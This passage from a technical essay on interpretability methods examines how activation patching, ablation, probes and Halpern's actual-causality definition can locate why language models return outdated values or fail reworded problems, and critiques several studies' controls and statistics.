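The second half is doubtful as an account of the error. In Qwen, copying the last feed-forward layer's output from the successful run into the failed run made the gap worse, by 20% of the difference between the runs. If that layer had been corrupting the answer in the failed run, replacing its output should have helped. Instead, the layer favoured the right value more in the failed run than in the successful one. A likely reason is the erasure that McGrath and colleagues described, in which late feed-forward layers lower whichever answer is ahead. The right answer is ahead in the successful run, so the output copied from that run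 lowers it. The same copy made the gap worse by a similar amount in Gemma and improved it slightly in Llama.

Restating the correct assignment in the prompt produces the largest improvement but gives the least evidence about where the error occurs, because it changes the prompt rather than correcting a lookup, and any head in the model may respond to that change. The task asks for the earlier of two assigned values, and models that fail tend to return the more recent one. When the prompt restates the correct assignment close to the question, the correct value becomes the most recent one, so a model that still takes whichever value came last would answer correctly. The result does show that the model can report the value and follow the format, which rules out some broader kinds of failure.

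Karim and colleagues describe two controls that would help, restating something irrelevant in the same format and restating the wrong value, but they report results only for the correct restatement. The probe can't make up for the missing results, because its accuracy had already fallen to 39% at a distance of 512 tokens. We therefore shouldn't assume that the final vector still held the right value at 1,024.

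### One error or an average over many

Karim and colleagues also singled out two heads in Gemma. Removing one of them from failed runs moved the answer gap towards the right value by 0.51, and removing the other moved it away by 0.32. These are averages over 159 pairs of prompts, so they suggest that the first head contributes to the errors overall, but the effect in any one pair may differ.

Suppose a head raises the answer gap by 1 on 95 prompts and lowers it by 9 on the other five. Its average effect is +0.5, so it would count as helpful in a study of all 100 prompts, and removing it would make the model slightly worse overall. But it may still be the reason the model fails on those five prompts. Similarly, a head that does harm on average may have no effect on a particular error.

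Philosophers distinguish type causality from actual causality (Halpern, 2015, *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*). "Smoking causes lung cancer" is a claim of type causality. "David's smoking caused his cancer last year" is a claim of actual causality, which concerns a particular event. The claim that a lookup caused one wrong answer is also a claim of actual causality.

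Joshi and colleagues argue that interpretability research often runs the two together. On their ladder of causal questions, patching and ablation support second-rung claims, usually about average behaviour over a set of prompts, while a claim about one particular prompt belongs on the third rung. Their example is a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Would it have said "Rome" if its vector in layer 5 had been the one for "The Colosseum is in"? The standard recipe for such a question has three steps:

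1. Work out from the actual run which background factors produced this outcome.
2. Change the one variable.
3. Compute the new outcome with the background factors held fixed.

Patching performs the second step. Joshi and colleagues say that it lacks the structural model the first and third steps require, which describes how the variables depend on one another and what stays the same. They also reviewed 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that the wording of about half could suggest more than the methods had established.

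An obvious objection is that rerunning the failed prompt with new attention weights is the counterfactual. Nobody can rerun a patient's life without the cigarettes, but researchers can rerun a language model with the same parameters and prompt, and nothing is left to chance if the model always picks the most probable token. Mueller, one of Joshi's co-authors, wrote in 2024 that counterfactuals are easy to obtain in neural networks because researchers control the entire computation.

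I think the objection succeeds for a narrow claim and fails for the one investigators usually want to make.

The rerun shows exactly what this model would have produced with these attention weights at this head. It does not show what would have happened if the lookup had gone right, because that condition does not specify how much attention moves, whether other heads change with it, or whether the query that misdirected the head changes too. A different query would have come from different computation in earlier layers, which might also have altered the answer by other routes. Joshi and colleagues say a structural model has to specify these details.

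### Two heads and the "but for" test

The usual test for a particular cause, in law as well as in interpretability, is whether the outcome would have happened without the suspected cause. Halpern discusses a standard example in which this test fails. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. The bottle would have broken even without Suzy's throw, so the test wrongly implies that her throw didn't cause it to break.

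Halpern's definition keeps the test but lets us hold other facts at the values they actually had. A set of events is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The events and the outcome both happened.
2. There is some way of changing those events that would have prevented the outcome, possibly while holding other things as they actually were.
3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

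Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because changing it alone doesn't save the bottle in any test of this kind.

Suppose a model answers "red" if head A or head B supplies "red", and "blue" if neither does. In overdetermination, both heads supply "red", and either alone would be enough. In what philosophers call preemption, A supplies "red" and B stays inactive unless A fails, as with the backup heads behind part of the hydra effect.

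| Change to the failed run | Both heads active | B is a backup |
|---|---|---|
| Remove A | "red" | "red" |
| Remove A, hold B as it was in the failed run | "red" | "blue" |
| Remove both | "blue" | "blue" |
| Cause under Halpern's definition | A and B together | A alone |

Under the simple test in the first row, A is not a cause in either case. When both heads are active, B is not a cause either, so the error has no cause. Under Halpern's definition, the two heads together are the cause in that case, and he calls each of them part of a cause. When B is only a backup, A alone is the cause under his definition, because B was inactive in the failed run and removing A while B is held inactive prevents the error.

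An investigator can run the experiment in the second row by freezing B while removing A, but Gupta and colleagues found that freezing can itself distort the result.

Mueller writes that, in cases of preemption, a simple ablation would reveal the acting head but miss the backup. This is true only if the backup is incomplete, because a perfect backup restores the answer and ablating the acting head then has no effect. Mueller also notes that, as of 2024, nobody had demonstrated true overdetermination in a large language model. The effects of components usually add up, so removing one of two sufficient heads would still change the answer gap even if the answer stayed the same.

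The reverse change helps too. If making head A alone fetch "red" in a successful run changes the answer to "red", then A is sufficient to produce the error in that run, regardless of the simple test's result. This test cannot show which head was acting in the failed run, because a backup head might also pass it.

Applying Halpern's definition to a whole model is infeasible. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) presents an algorithm that finds every minimal cause of a small network's prediction among its true-or-false input features. It handled up to 28 features within three minutes per case. Llama-3.1-8B has far more heads than that, 1,024, and their outputs are not simply true or false. The algorithm also found more than one minimal cause in 68.7% of the cases examined, so even a complete search may not identify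 a single cause.

The second condition, that some change to the suspected cause would have prevented the outcome, creates a further difficulty for attention heads. A throw has only one alternative, not throwing, but a head's output is a vector with thousands of entries, and for nearly any late head some value of that vector would make the model answer "blue". Taken literally, the definition therefore counts almost every late head as a cause of the error, which is a more formal version of the late push problem. An investigator can avoid this by allowing only outputs that the head produces in matched successful runs. By that standard, the suspected head did not cause the failure, even though correcting it repaired the answer, because it contributed −2.4 in both runs.

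## A full diagnosis: answers that return an outdated value

Guo and colleagues applied most of the tests described so far to the kind of error in the code prompt, which they call stale binding. They trace it to attention drift, in which the model attends more to old values than to the current one. The evidence is unusually complete for a single kind of error, but it comes from several models and sets of prompts, and they did not run every test on any one model.

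### The wrong answers

Guo and colleagues collected 333 wrong answers from Qwen2.5-7B on 900 prompts in which the queried variable had two, four or eight old values. All but two of the wrong answers were old values of that variable. Longer prompts made these failures more common. With eight old values, accuracy fell from 51% on 20-line prompts to 38% on 80-line prompts.

The model also seems to have had some information about the order of the values. With two old values, all 54 old-value answers were the more recent one. With eight, 72 of 164 were the most recent and none were the first, whereas a random choice among the old values would give about 20 of each.

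This pattern depends on the test procedure and the answer format. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, compared 39 models using a different procedure and found that the earliest values intrude instead. On a separate benchmark of changing preferences, Qwen2.5-7B was right about 70% of the time in both answer formats, but old preferences made up 82% of its errors when it wrote its answer freely and 29% when it chose from a list.

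The behaviour rules out guessing and confusion between variables, but we can't conclude anything about attention from it, because quite different faults produce the same symptom. Guo and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8, which reasons in writing before it answers, on logs of 2,048 operations that move items between 16 slots. It got 18 of 40 questions right and ran out of space on nine. All 13 of its wrong answers named an item that had been in the slot earlier. In one of them, Opus correctly traced the slot backwards through 210 moves, then followed the wrong slot at the next move. The answer was outdated, but the visible mistake was a slip in a long written procedure.

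### The current value is still readable

Guo and colleagues used 1,200 conversations for the probe and attention measurements. In each, a user changes preferences about music, meals or learning style and then asks for the current value of one of them. Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly in 471 conversations and returned an old value in 589.

In half of these conversations, the user mentions after the update that they still think about the most recent old value when comparing options, which a reader could take as a change of mind. This half produced 507 of the 589 old-value answers. When the researchers reworded the mention to mark the value as no longer current, Qwen's accuracy on that half rose from 12% to 63%. Many of the "errors" may therefore be reasonable readings of an ambiguous conversation, but not all, since Qwen still returned an old value in about a quarter of the reworded conversations.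 The internal measurements all use the original wording.

The probe reads the final layer's vector at the answer position and assigns a probability to each of 21 possible values. On old-value errors, it gave the current value an average probability of 84.8% in Qwen2.5-7B and 82.2% in Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained on randomly reassigned labels gave the current value only 3.2 to 6.4%. After adjusting for prompt length, the original probe's scores were about 7 points lower on these errors than on correct answers.

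This is good evidence that information about the current value reached the final position in most failures. At least one head must have moved it there, as in the errors that Karim and colleagues probed. The probe therefore counts against both a failure to encode the update and the simplest kind of misdirected lookup, in which attention fetches only the old value.

It does not show where the computation went wrong after that. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, explain why with a small example. Let the right answer $Z$ be 0 or 1, let the final vector contain $Z$ exactly, and let the model's scores for the two answers be:

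$$\text{score}_0 = 0 \qquad \text{score}_1 = Z - 2$$

The model always answers 0, because the second score is −2 or −1, which is always lower than the first. Whenever $Z$ is 1, the model is wrong and a probe on the final vector is right. A probe on the two scores alone would also be right, since a second score of −1 always means that $Z$ is 1. The step from vector to scores therefore lost no information about $Z$.

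Ravulapalli and Chadha ran the comparison on Pythia-1.4B, using a task in which the model recalls which item goes with which name. On 193 prompts that the fully trained model got wrong, a decoder trained on the final vector found the right answer 14% of the time, and one trained on the scores found it 18% of the time. A finer measure of their accuracy showed no detectable difference either, although the decoders had only 20 training examples per answer. Guo and colleagues did not run this comparison. In their failures, the current value may have been a close second in the scores or far behind, and the probe would look much the same in both cases. *Legible Failures* (2026), a related study of such errors, concludes that its own probes rule out one account of the error, that the output stage has no access to the right value, "without supplying another".

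### Where the attention went

To measure attention drift, Guo and colleagues added up the attention from the answer position to old and current assignments and calculated the old values' share:

$$\rho_{\text{old}} = \frac{A_{\text{old}}}{A_{\text{old}} + A_{\text{current}}}$$

Averaged over all heads and adjusted for prompt length, this share was 19.4 percentage points higher in Qwen's failures than in its correct answers (95% interval 17.9 to 21.0). In Llama, it was 1.2 points higher (−0.5 to 2.8). The two models answered the same conversations and had nearly identical probe results, but only Qwen shows a clear difference in attention. Drift may still occur in Llama's failures, because an average over all heads could hide a change in a few of them, but this measurement gives no reason to think it does.

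Qwen's 19.4 points also need some caution because the ambiguous mention appeared in 86% of its old-value errors but 16% of its correct answers, and the adjustment accounts only for length. The mention could have changed both the attention and the answer, just as a player's fame could affect both in the basketball questions. Comparing errors with correct answers within the half of the conversations without the mention, where Qwen gave 82 old values and 396 right answers, would remove this problem.

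A second comparison showed that conflicting updates pull attention towards old values even in correct answers. It paired each conversation with one of the same token length that had no conflicting update. The shift appeared in five models at every stage the researchers measured, in query-key matching as well as attention. But most of these models rarely returned the old value on this test. For example, Llama-3.1-8B did so in 2 of 72 trials and Qwen2.5-7B in 1 of 72.

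The attention pattern on errors also changes with the task. *Diagnosing Retrieval Bias Under Multiple In-Context Knowledge Updates in Large Language Models* (Qiao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined the same two models on lists that update one fact 32 times. On wrong answers, Llama's attention went to the earlier values, while Qwen's gathered near the end of the list but spread over neighbouring values. An investigator who saw only this study would probably attribute attention drift to Llama and not to Qwen. Qiao and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational.

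Even a shift in attention that researchers cause deliberately may not affect the answer. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, gave models short texts in which two boxes swap their contents. In one group of heads in Llama-3.1-8B, they changed the keys at the box labels to match a different query. This moved attention strongly towards the other box, but the answer gap moved by only −0.02. Changing the keys at the objects instead moved attention about half as much but shifted the gap by 2.70, compared with 1.02 for a random change. The effect of a shift in attention depends on which positions gain weight and what the head reads there.

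### Replacing keys in Qwen

To test for causes, Guo and colleagues returned to the simpler reassignment prompts and built 120 pairs of failed and successful prompts. The successful prompt differs only in assigning the earlier values to other variables, as in the "door = red" version of the code prompt. They patched one part of the computation at a time, and the table gives the average recovery.

| Copied into Qwen2.5-7B's failed run | Recovery |
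|---|---|
| Residual stream, early and middle layers | −0.5% |
| Residual stream, late layers | 78.1% |
| Keys of the old assignments | 49.2% |
| Key of the current assignment | −21.3% |
| Keys of all assignments | 11.1% |
| Query at the final position | 11.2% |
| Head outputs (approximate) | 36.0% |
| Late feed-forward outputs | 13.2% |

The largest percentage is the least informative, because a vector copied from a late layer may already contain the answer. Copying the old assignments' keys gives much better evidence, because it changes where heads attend without directly changing what they read. This recovered about half the gap, so the match between the query and the old assignments contributes substantially to the failure. The percentages do not measure how many of the 120 answers became correct.

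In the failed run, the key at "red" correctly marks it as a value of code, so it would be a mistake to call the old keys faulty. The copied key marks "red" as a value of door, which removes a competitor that really is in the prompt. The model lacks something that makes "blue" match better than "red" when both belong to the same variable.

The negative result fits this reading. In the successful run, "blue" is the only value that code ever had, so its key doesn't have to mark it as a replacement. Copying that key into the failed run made the result worse, possibly because the failed run's own key already contained some trace of the update, which helped but was too weak to correct the answer. Guo and colleagues did not test this explanation. The effects also aren't additive, since 49.2 and −21.3 sum to 27.9, but copying all the keys together recovered only 11.1%.

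Other studies support the idea that old values remain in competition until the question arrives. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) probed CodeLlama-13B at the end of texts in which objects move between boxes. The probes were almost 90% accurate at detecting whether an object was in the box in question (chance is 50%), but less than 30% accurate at locating objects among all the boxes (chance is about 12%). Tang and colleagues conclude that the model does not keep an updated record of every box, but gathers the relevant operations in parallel once the question is clear. Oh and Demberg likewise found that patching the position where the answer begins had a stronger effect than patching the end of the sentence that describes the swap.

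The Qwen experiment does not identify any heads. Searching only among the retrieval heads may miss the relevant ones, because Guo and colleagues found that the heads that pick out the latest assignment are mostly different from retrieval heads. Only two of the top eight heads for picking out the latest assignment were among the top 16 for copying from a single assignment, and the two rankings were unrelated across all heads.

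### Heads in Pythia-160M

To identify individual heads, the researchers switched to Pythia-160M, which has only 144 heads. On prompts with four reassignments, the model gave 466 correct answers, 142 old values and 40 other answers. The researchers ranked the heads on 43 matched pairs and tested them on 53 others. Replacing the outputs of 12 heads had 81% of the effect of replacing the outputs of all 144. The largest single contributions were 36% from L8H10 (head 10 in layer 8) and 19% from L8H2.

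For these two heads, they measured the query-key match and the value pathway separately. The match margin in the table is the current assignment's score minus the score of the best-matching old assignment. The value margin measures how strongly the current assignment's transformed value vector favours the right word before the attention weight is applied.

| Head | Answer | Match margin | Weight on current value | Value margin |
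|---|---|---|---|---|
| L8H10 | Correct | 1.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| L8H10 | Old value | −0.26 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| L8H2 | Correct | 1.86 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| L8H2 | Old value | −6.31 | 0.08 | 0.18 |

Here the attention weights do differ between failures and successes. The rest of the table shows what an attention map does not, that both heads would pass on the current value about as well in failures as in successes if they attended to it. This supports the investigator's first claim, that the head attended to the wrong place, and is evidence against a fault in the information held at the current position.

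Ablating the heads that the researchers had selected for promoting old values corrected 38.4% of 73 errors held out from the selection. Ablating random sets of heads from the same layers corrected 8.7% on average, with 95% of the sets correcting between 0.8% and 29.9%. The selected heads clearly matter more than a typical random set, although some random sets came fairly close. More than 60% of the errors remained after the selected heads were removed. Other heads may have been supplying the old value all along, or may have begun to do so after the removal.

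Removing the heads that favour the current value turned only 4% of 81 correct answers into old values, compared with 3% for random sets of heads. If the errors happened because a few dedicated heads failed to fetch the current value, removing those heads should have produced similar errors. Backup heads could explain why it didn't. So far, though, the ablation evidence concerns heads that pull towards old values and doesn't identify a set of heads that correct answers depend on.

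The researchers then looked for the cause of the poor match. For L8H2, copying the keys from the successful run helped much more than copying the query. For L8H10, the larger contributor, the uncertainty was too wide to tell whether the keys or the query caused the poor match. The researchers also replaced the outputs of 12 earlier components that feed into L8H2's key (11 heads and one feed-forward layer, in layers 3 to 7). This recovered 86% of the gap in the match and 75% of the answer gap, while replacing random sets of the same size from the same layers recovered 4% and 6%.

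This is the study's strongest evidence for a specific pathway, and it places the source of the error before L8H2. Earlier layers give that head keys that match badly, so it attends to the old value. The 75% is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that L8H2 accounts for only 19% of the effect of replacing every head. The new outputs may also have influenced other heads, or the two percentages may not be on comparable scales. Guo and colleagues also note that they have not shown that the 12 components encode the order of assignments.

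### Why an old value can match as well as the current one

A simplified one-layer transformer provides a possible explanation. Many language models use rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that grows with its position. How well they match then rises and falls with the distance between them. Guo and colleagues give an example with a single wave that repeats every 10 positions. With the current value at distance 1 and an old value at distance 5, the odds are about 6 to 1 in favour of the current one. If both are five positions further away, the odds are about 6 to 1 in favour of the old one, although their order is the same. A trained model can learn other ways to mark the latest value, but this encoding does not guarantee that the latest value matches best.

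The number of old values also matters. If the current value's score exceeds each of $k$ old values' scores by $\Delta$, its share of their combined attention is:

$$\frac{1}{1 + k\,e^{-\Delta}}$$

With a lead of 2, the current value's share is 0.88 when there is one old value, 0.65 when there are four and 0.48 when there are eight. In the simplified model, this share is also the probability of a right answer, so adding old values causes more errors even if the current value's score never changes.

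The second argument does not fully explain the errors, because Qwen always gave its most probable answer in these tests. At a share of 0.48, the current value still has more than seven times the weight of any single old value (about 0.065 each), so a model that simply copied in proportion to attention would still answer correctly. Dilution can shrink the answer gap, but the gap becomes negative only if a particular old value matches better than the current one or gains support from elsewhere. The average margin of −0.26 in L8H10 is an example of an old value matching better. The measurements do not show whether rotary encoding causes this.

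### The same repair at two moments

If the fault lay in how the model encodes the update, repairing the encoding should prevent the error. Guo and colleagues tested this in Pythia-160M by replacing the update's key with the one from a matching conversation that the model gets right. This corrected 92.8% of the failures when the question came immediately after the update, but only 8.7% of the same failures when the rest of the conversation came before the question. Replacing the query instead corrected 77% and 6%, respectively. As a check, they replaced each key and query with itself, which corrected nothing.

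An investigator who ran only the first version would have had strong evidence that the error occurred at the update. In the second version, the repair does not last. The later text mentions the old value again, which gives the model a new position to attend to, and the repaired key does not correct that position. The experiment does not separate the effect of this mention from that of the other intervening text.

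Other measurements from Pythia fit a gradual process. Of 121 matched failures, 39 already favoured the old value just after the update, and 82 did so only later. The probe's average probability for the current value fell from 0.81 after the update to 0.35 at the final question, where randomly labelled probes reached at most about 0.22. By the end, the current value is much harder to read in Pythia than in Qwen or Llama, so a pure failure of selection describes Pythia less well.

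The answer can also still be changed at the last layer. Adding a vector there that favours the known current value reduced the original kind of error by 39.5 percentage points more than adding a random vector in Qwen, and by 69.5 points more in Llama. Near the middle of the network, the advantage was −1.1 points in Qwen and 1.8 in Llama. Pushing the model towards a known answer this late does not diagnose the error. For example, in an early training checkpoint of Pythia-1.4B, Ravulapalli and Chadha repaired 239 of 298 failures by steering towards the known answer, but only 56 by steering towards whatever answer a probe could read.

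### Redirecting attention

The last experiment corrects the lookup itself. A program finds the current and old values in the conversation. The researchers then add a bias $\beta$ to the current value's attention scores in selected heads and subtract it from the old values' scores, which multiplies the ratio of current to old attention by $e^{2\beta}$. They set $\beta$ separately for each prompt to reach a target ratio in five models, and use one fixed $\beta$ in the other two.

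| Model | Bias | Heads | Old-value errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Adaptive | 32 | 678 of 711 (95%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Adaptive | 32 | 514 of 541 (95%) |
| Gemma-2-9B | Adaptive | 32 | 407 of 455 (89%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Adaptive | 16 | 395 of 467 (85%) |
| Mistral-7B | Adaptive | 32 | 564 of 674 (84%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed | 8 | 208 of 487 (43%) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Fixed | 8 | 13 of 491 (3%) |

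The controls show that where these heads attend affects the answer. Applying the bias at random positions changed accuracy by less than half a point on average. In the five adaptive models, applying it to random heads from the same layers slightly lowered average accuracy. Reversing the direction lowered accuracy in every model, by as much as 28 points.

Correcting errors by redirecting the selected heads' attention does not show that their attention caused those errors. In Llama-3.1-8B, their attention to old values was about the same in failures and correct answers, yet redirecting it corrected 85% of the failures. We would expect this if the selected heads copy whatever they attend to. In the adaptive models, the researchers chose heads by how strongly a small redirection would favour the right answer. They chose the target ratio for the accuracy it produced, rather than taking it from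 the heads' behaviour in successful runs. The target was about 55 to 1 for most of these models, so the correction may be much larger than any the heads make by themselves. The researchers matched the random heads to the selected ones by layer but not by whether they copy tokens, which would have been a harder comparison.

For Qwen2.5-14B, the researchers chose heads by attention alone, taking those whose preference for old values differed most between failures and correct answers. An attention map would make these heads look most responsible, but redirecting them corrected 13 of 491 errors. This result isn't fairly comparable with those for the other models, because the run used fewer heads and a fixed bias that multiplied the ratio by only about 55. In Qwen2.5-7B, the fixed bias multiplied the ratio by nearly 9 million and 279 of 487 errors still remained, so those errors depend at least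 partly on something outside the eight heads.

Guo and colleagues write in their appendix that the experiment supports control over selection, "not unique heads or a shared native cause of errors". They also warn against attributing the result for the 14-billion-parameter model to its size, because the methods differed.

### Which claims hold in which model

The three models that the researchers examined most closely support different parts of the account.

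| Claim | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current value is readable in failures | Yes | Yes | Yes, but much less so by the end |
| Attention favours old values more in failures than in successes | Yes, though the ambiguous mention may explain part of it | No clear difference | Yes, in two heads |
| Matching with old assignments helps cause failures | Yes, about half the gap | Not tested in failed runs | Yes |
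| Identified heads contribute to failures | Not established | Not established | Yes, as a group |
| Redirecting attention corrects failures | 43% | 85% | Not tested |

The evidence shows that redirecting Llama's attention changes its answers, but it does not establish that attention drift causes the model's errors.

For Qwen2.5-7B, there is a good causal case that matching with old assignments contributes to the error. The cause has been narrowed down to a pathway, the keys at those positions, but no further. The case also combines results from two sets of prompts, since the probe and attention results come from the conversations and the key replacements come from the reassignment task. The two kinds of failure may well share a mechanism, but nobody has tested this by replacing keys in the conversations.

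The error can be located most precisely in Pythia-160M, where the evidence points to a small group of late heads. Two of these match the old value too well, and at least one of the two receives poor keys from a dozen components in earlier layers. Pythia-160M has about a fiftieth as many parameters as Qwen2.5-7B, and the researchers used it because the same search is impractical in larger models. Even in Pythia-160M, the results are averages over dozens of failures. For any one outdated answer, an investigator could say in advance only that removing the suspected heads has slightly more than a one-in-three chance of correcting it.

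## Errors with no single location

When Guo and colleagues removed the suspected heads from Pythia-160M, more than 60% of the errors remained. An error that remains after such a test may arise at a different lookup, be spread over so many components that no small group is responsible, or have a definite location that the test could not detect. These cases are hard to tell apart because in all of them an investigator can patch one component after another and still get the wrong answer.

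### Sorting errors by whether a patch repairs them

In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) used patching to sort errors into classes. They reworded 677 school mathematics problems without changing their meaning, by swapping the characters' names or rewriting numbers, such as "60%" as "60 percent". Mistral-7B solved the original but failed the reworded version in 45.1% of cases, Llama-3-8B in 33.5% and Qwen2.5-7B in 28.8%.

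They examined the first 60 of these failures in each model. They copied vectors from the original problem's run into the reworded problem's run, one layer at a time, at the positions where the two diverged. In a separate test, they set the output of one attention or feed-forward layer to zero and checked whether this corrected the answer.

| | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
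| Failures repaired by patching | 43 of 60 (71.7%) | 3 of 60 (5.0%) | 0 of 60 |
| Attention layers whose removal repaired a failure (average) | 5.78 | 1.13 | 1.75 |
| Feed-forward layers whose removal repaired a failure (average) | 4.95 | 0.78 | 2.15 |
| Class | Localized | Distributed | Entangled |

Han and colleagues call a model's failures localized if patching repairs more than 50% of them. If patching repairs less than 10%, they call the failures distributed when removing attention layers repairs more of them, and entangled when removing feed-forward layers repairs more.

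The difference between Llama and the other two models is far too large to be due to chance. However, each class contains only one model, so the 10% and 50% cutoffs are untested, and a model with a rate between them would have no class. With 60 failures, the 95% interval for Mistral's rate runs from about 1% to 14%, which includes the 10% cutoff.

The distinction between distributed and entangled failures has much weaker support. Removing an attention layer repaired 27 of Mistral's failures and 24 of Qwen's, while removing a feed-forward layer repaired 21 and 29. If the two counts for each model were independent, differences at least this large would occur by chance about 26% of the time for Mistral and 36% for Qwen. But each model's two counts come from the same 60 failures, so a proper test requires the number of failures that both removals repaired.

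The name "localized" is also questionable, because removing any one of nearly six attention layers or five feed-forward layers repaired the average Llama failure. Han and colleagues suggest that the error passes through a narrow pathway, but Llama may have favored the wrong answer so slightly that many disturbances could change its output. Removing a single layer also repaired nearly half of the failures in the two models whose failures supposedly have no location. Comparing these removals with random disturbances of the same size would help to interpret both results.

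Qwen's result of zero may reflect a problem with the patches. A first-layer patch that covers every position where the two prompts differ almost turns the reworded problem back into the original, which the model solves. It should therefore repair nearly every failure, wherever the error arises. The patches may have covered only some of the differing positions or paired the wrong positions, since a new name can have more tokens than the old one and shift everything after it.

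As a further check, the researchers tried to repair the failures by fine-tuning selected layers or adding correction vectors. The best method fixed 12.2% of the failures in Llama, 7.2% in Qwen and 5.2% in Mistral, which they take to validate the classes. But each class contained only one model, so Llama had a one-in-three chance of having the highest repair rate even if the classes were unrelated to how easily failures can be repaired.

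### A null result that the test would produce anyway

Zhang (2026) reports an even more consistent null result in *Encoded but Disconnected*, which studies three vision-language models, models that answer questions about images. In the main test, the models had to determine whether a picture contained a particular object. Zhang read the vectors in each model's middle layers as though they came from the final layer. In 68 to 91% of the errors, depending on the model, the right answer was the top-scoring word in at least one of those middle layers.

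To test whether this encoded answer affected the output, Zhang copied vectors from questions that the model had answered correctly. Each of these donor questions had the opposite right answer, so that the patch could not carry the right answer across. Patching whole vectors repaired none of 50 errors in LLaVA-1.5-7B and none of 44 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In InternVL3-8B, it repaired at most one of 50 at any combination of layer and position. Zhang concludes that the encoded answer is not causally active.

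The choice of donors makes this conclusion unreliable. Suppose a picture contains a chair and the model wrongly answers "no". The donor is then a question to which the model correctly answered "no", so the copied vector pushes the model towards the wrong answer it already gave. The answer should stay "no" whether or not the middle layers influence it. Questions with more than two possible answers would avoid this problem. If the right answer is "blue" and the donor's is "gold", a change to "blue" suggests that the copied vector repaired the computation, while a change to "gold" suggests that it transplanted the donor's answer.

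It is also doubtful that the middle layers encode the right answer. When a model wrongly answered "no", "yes" was the top word in some middle layer 95 to 100% of the time, but when it wrongly answered "yes", "no" was the top word less than 5% of the time. The middle layers may therefore favour "yes" whatever the picture shows.

Zhang divided the errors into three classes using observations from a single run:

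- **Prior-override:** the wrong answer is the one the model tends to give by default.
- **Encoded-but-disconnected:** the wrong answer goes against the default, and the right answer was the top word in a middle layer.
- **Perception failure:** the wrong answer goes against the default, and the right answer was never the top word in those layers.

Zhang takes the classes' different responses to two interventions as evidence that the classes are mechanistically real. Adding LLaVA's middle-layer scores to its final scores corrected 122 of 142 encoded-but-disconnected errors and none of 51 prior-override errors. Telling Qwen to say yes when in doubt corrected 31 of 158 prior-override errors and none of the others. But LLaVA's default is "yes" and Qwen's is "no", so the corrected errors were wrong "no" answers in both models. Both interventions probably push towards "yes", which can't correct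 a wrong "yes". Whether the wrong answer was "yes" or "no" could therefore explain these results without any difference in mechanism.

Patching single heads produced one exception, head 2 in layer 20 of InternVL3. It repaired 13 of 50 errors and then 16 of 50 in a new sample. In the new sample, Zhang also tried four substitutes:

| Intervention | Errors repaired |
|---|---|
| Donor's output at this head | 16 of 50 |
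| Random vector of the same length | 7 of 50 |
| Zero vector | 5 of 50 |
| Same head number, one layer earlier | 3 of 50 |
| Neighbouring head in the same layer | 0 of 50 |

Zhang calls the head causal but does not say what it computes, and this caution is justified. The head gives 96% of its attention to its own position, and neither "yes" nor "no" is among the five words its output favours most. The difference from the random vector is borderline (p = 0.056), so the size of the disturbance seems to matter as well as its location. In addition, the donors carried the wrong answer, so a repair is more likely to come from disrupting the head than from restoring its correct behaviour.

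The search of Qwen's heads found almost nothing, but it is unclear how much it covered. Zhang reports 12,600 patched runs, while multiplying the stated numbers of layers, positions, heads and pairs gives 100,800.

### What a null result can mean

A null result is informative only if the same procedure can succeed. An investigator should therefore first try a patch that ought to work, such as copying every differing position at the first layer. If that repairs the answer but smaller patches don't, several explanations remain:

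| Possible explanation | Follow-up test |
|---|---|
| The patch used the wrong unit | Patch whole layers and groups of heads, then split them into queries, keys and values |
| The successful prompt was a poor match | Repeat with a closer prompt whose positions line up, and with a different kind of contrast |
| Several components each supply the wrong value | Patch them together, and measure the answer gap after each single patch |
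| Two components have an effect only together | Patch each alone and then both |
| The error really is spread out | Patch growing sets of components and compare them with random sets of the same size |

The unit examined for an error can be too large or too small. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us? (2026)* found that the components that mattered for one example of a task mostly mattered for other examples too, but many of the same feed-forward layers also mattered for unrelated tasks. Individual neurons were more specific to a task but varied between examples. When a model writes out its reasoning, as in the mathematics problems, the relevant unit may also be a written step, so a patch to the prompt may miss an error that began in the third line of that reasoning.

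In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) ranked the heads of GPT-2 Small by restoring good values in failed runs, and again by inserting bad values into successful runs. The two rankings correlated at 0.996 when the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. On the names task, the correlation was 0.919 when the prompts swapped the two names, but 0.509 when one prompt used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 Medium, the correlation with three unrelated names was 0.15. A null result from only one of these methods is therefore weaker evidence when the prompts differ a lot.

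**Joint effects.** Suppose the answer gap is −5 and patching either A or B leaves the answer wrong. Four runs help to explain why. If $g_0$ is the gap with neither patched, $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the gaps with one patched, and $g_{AB}$ is the gap with both patched, then:

$$\text{interaction} = g_{AB} - g_A - g_B + g_0$$

| | Neither | A | B | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate sources of "red" | −5 | −2 | −2 | +1 | 0 |
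| A query and the keys it must match | −5 | −5 | −5 | +1 | +6 |
| Two of 30 small contributors | −5 | −4.8 | −4.8 | −4.6 | 0 |

No single patch corrects the answer in any of these cases, but the cases differ in how patching changes the answer gap. Patching one separate source changes the gap substantially, patching one small contributor barely changes it, and patching the query and keys changes it only if they are patched together. In the last row, correcting the answer would require patching 26 of the 30 contributors. Han and colleagues report how many answers became right, so their null results can't distinguish these cases.

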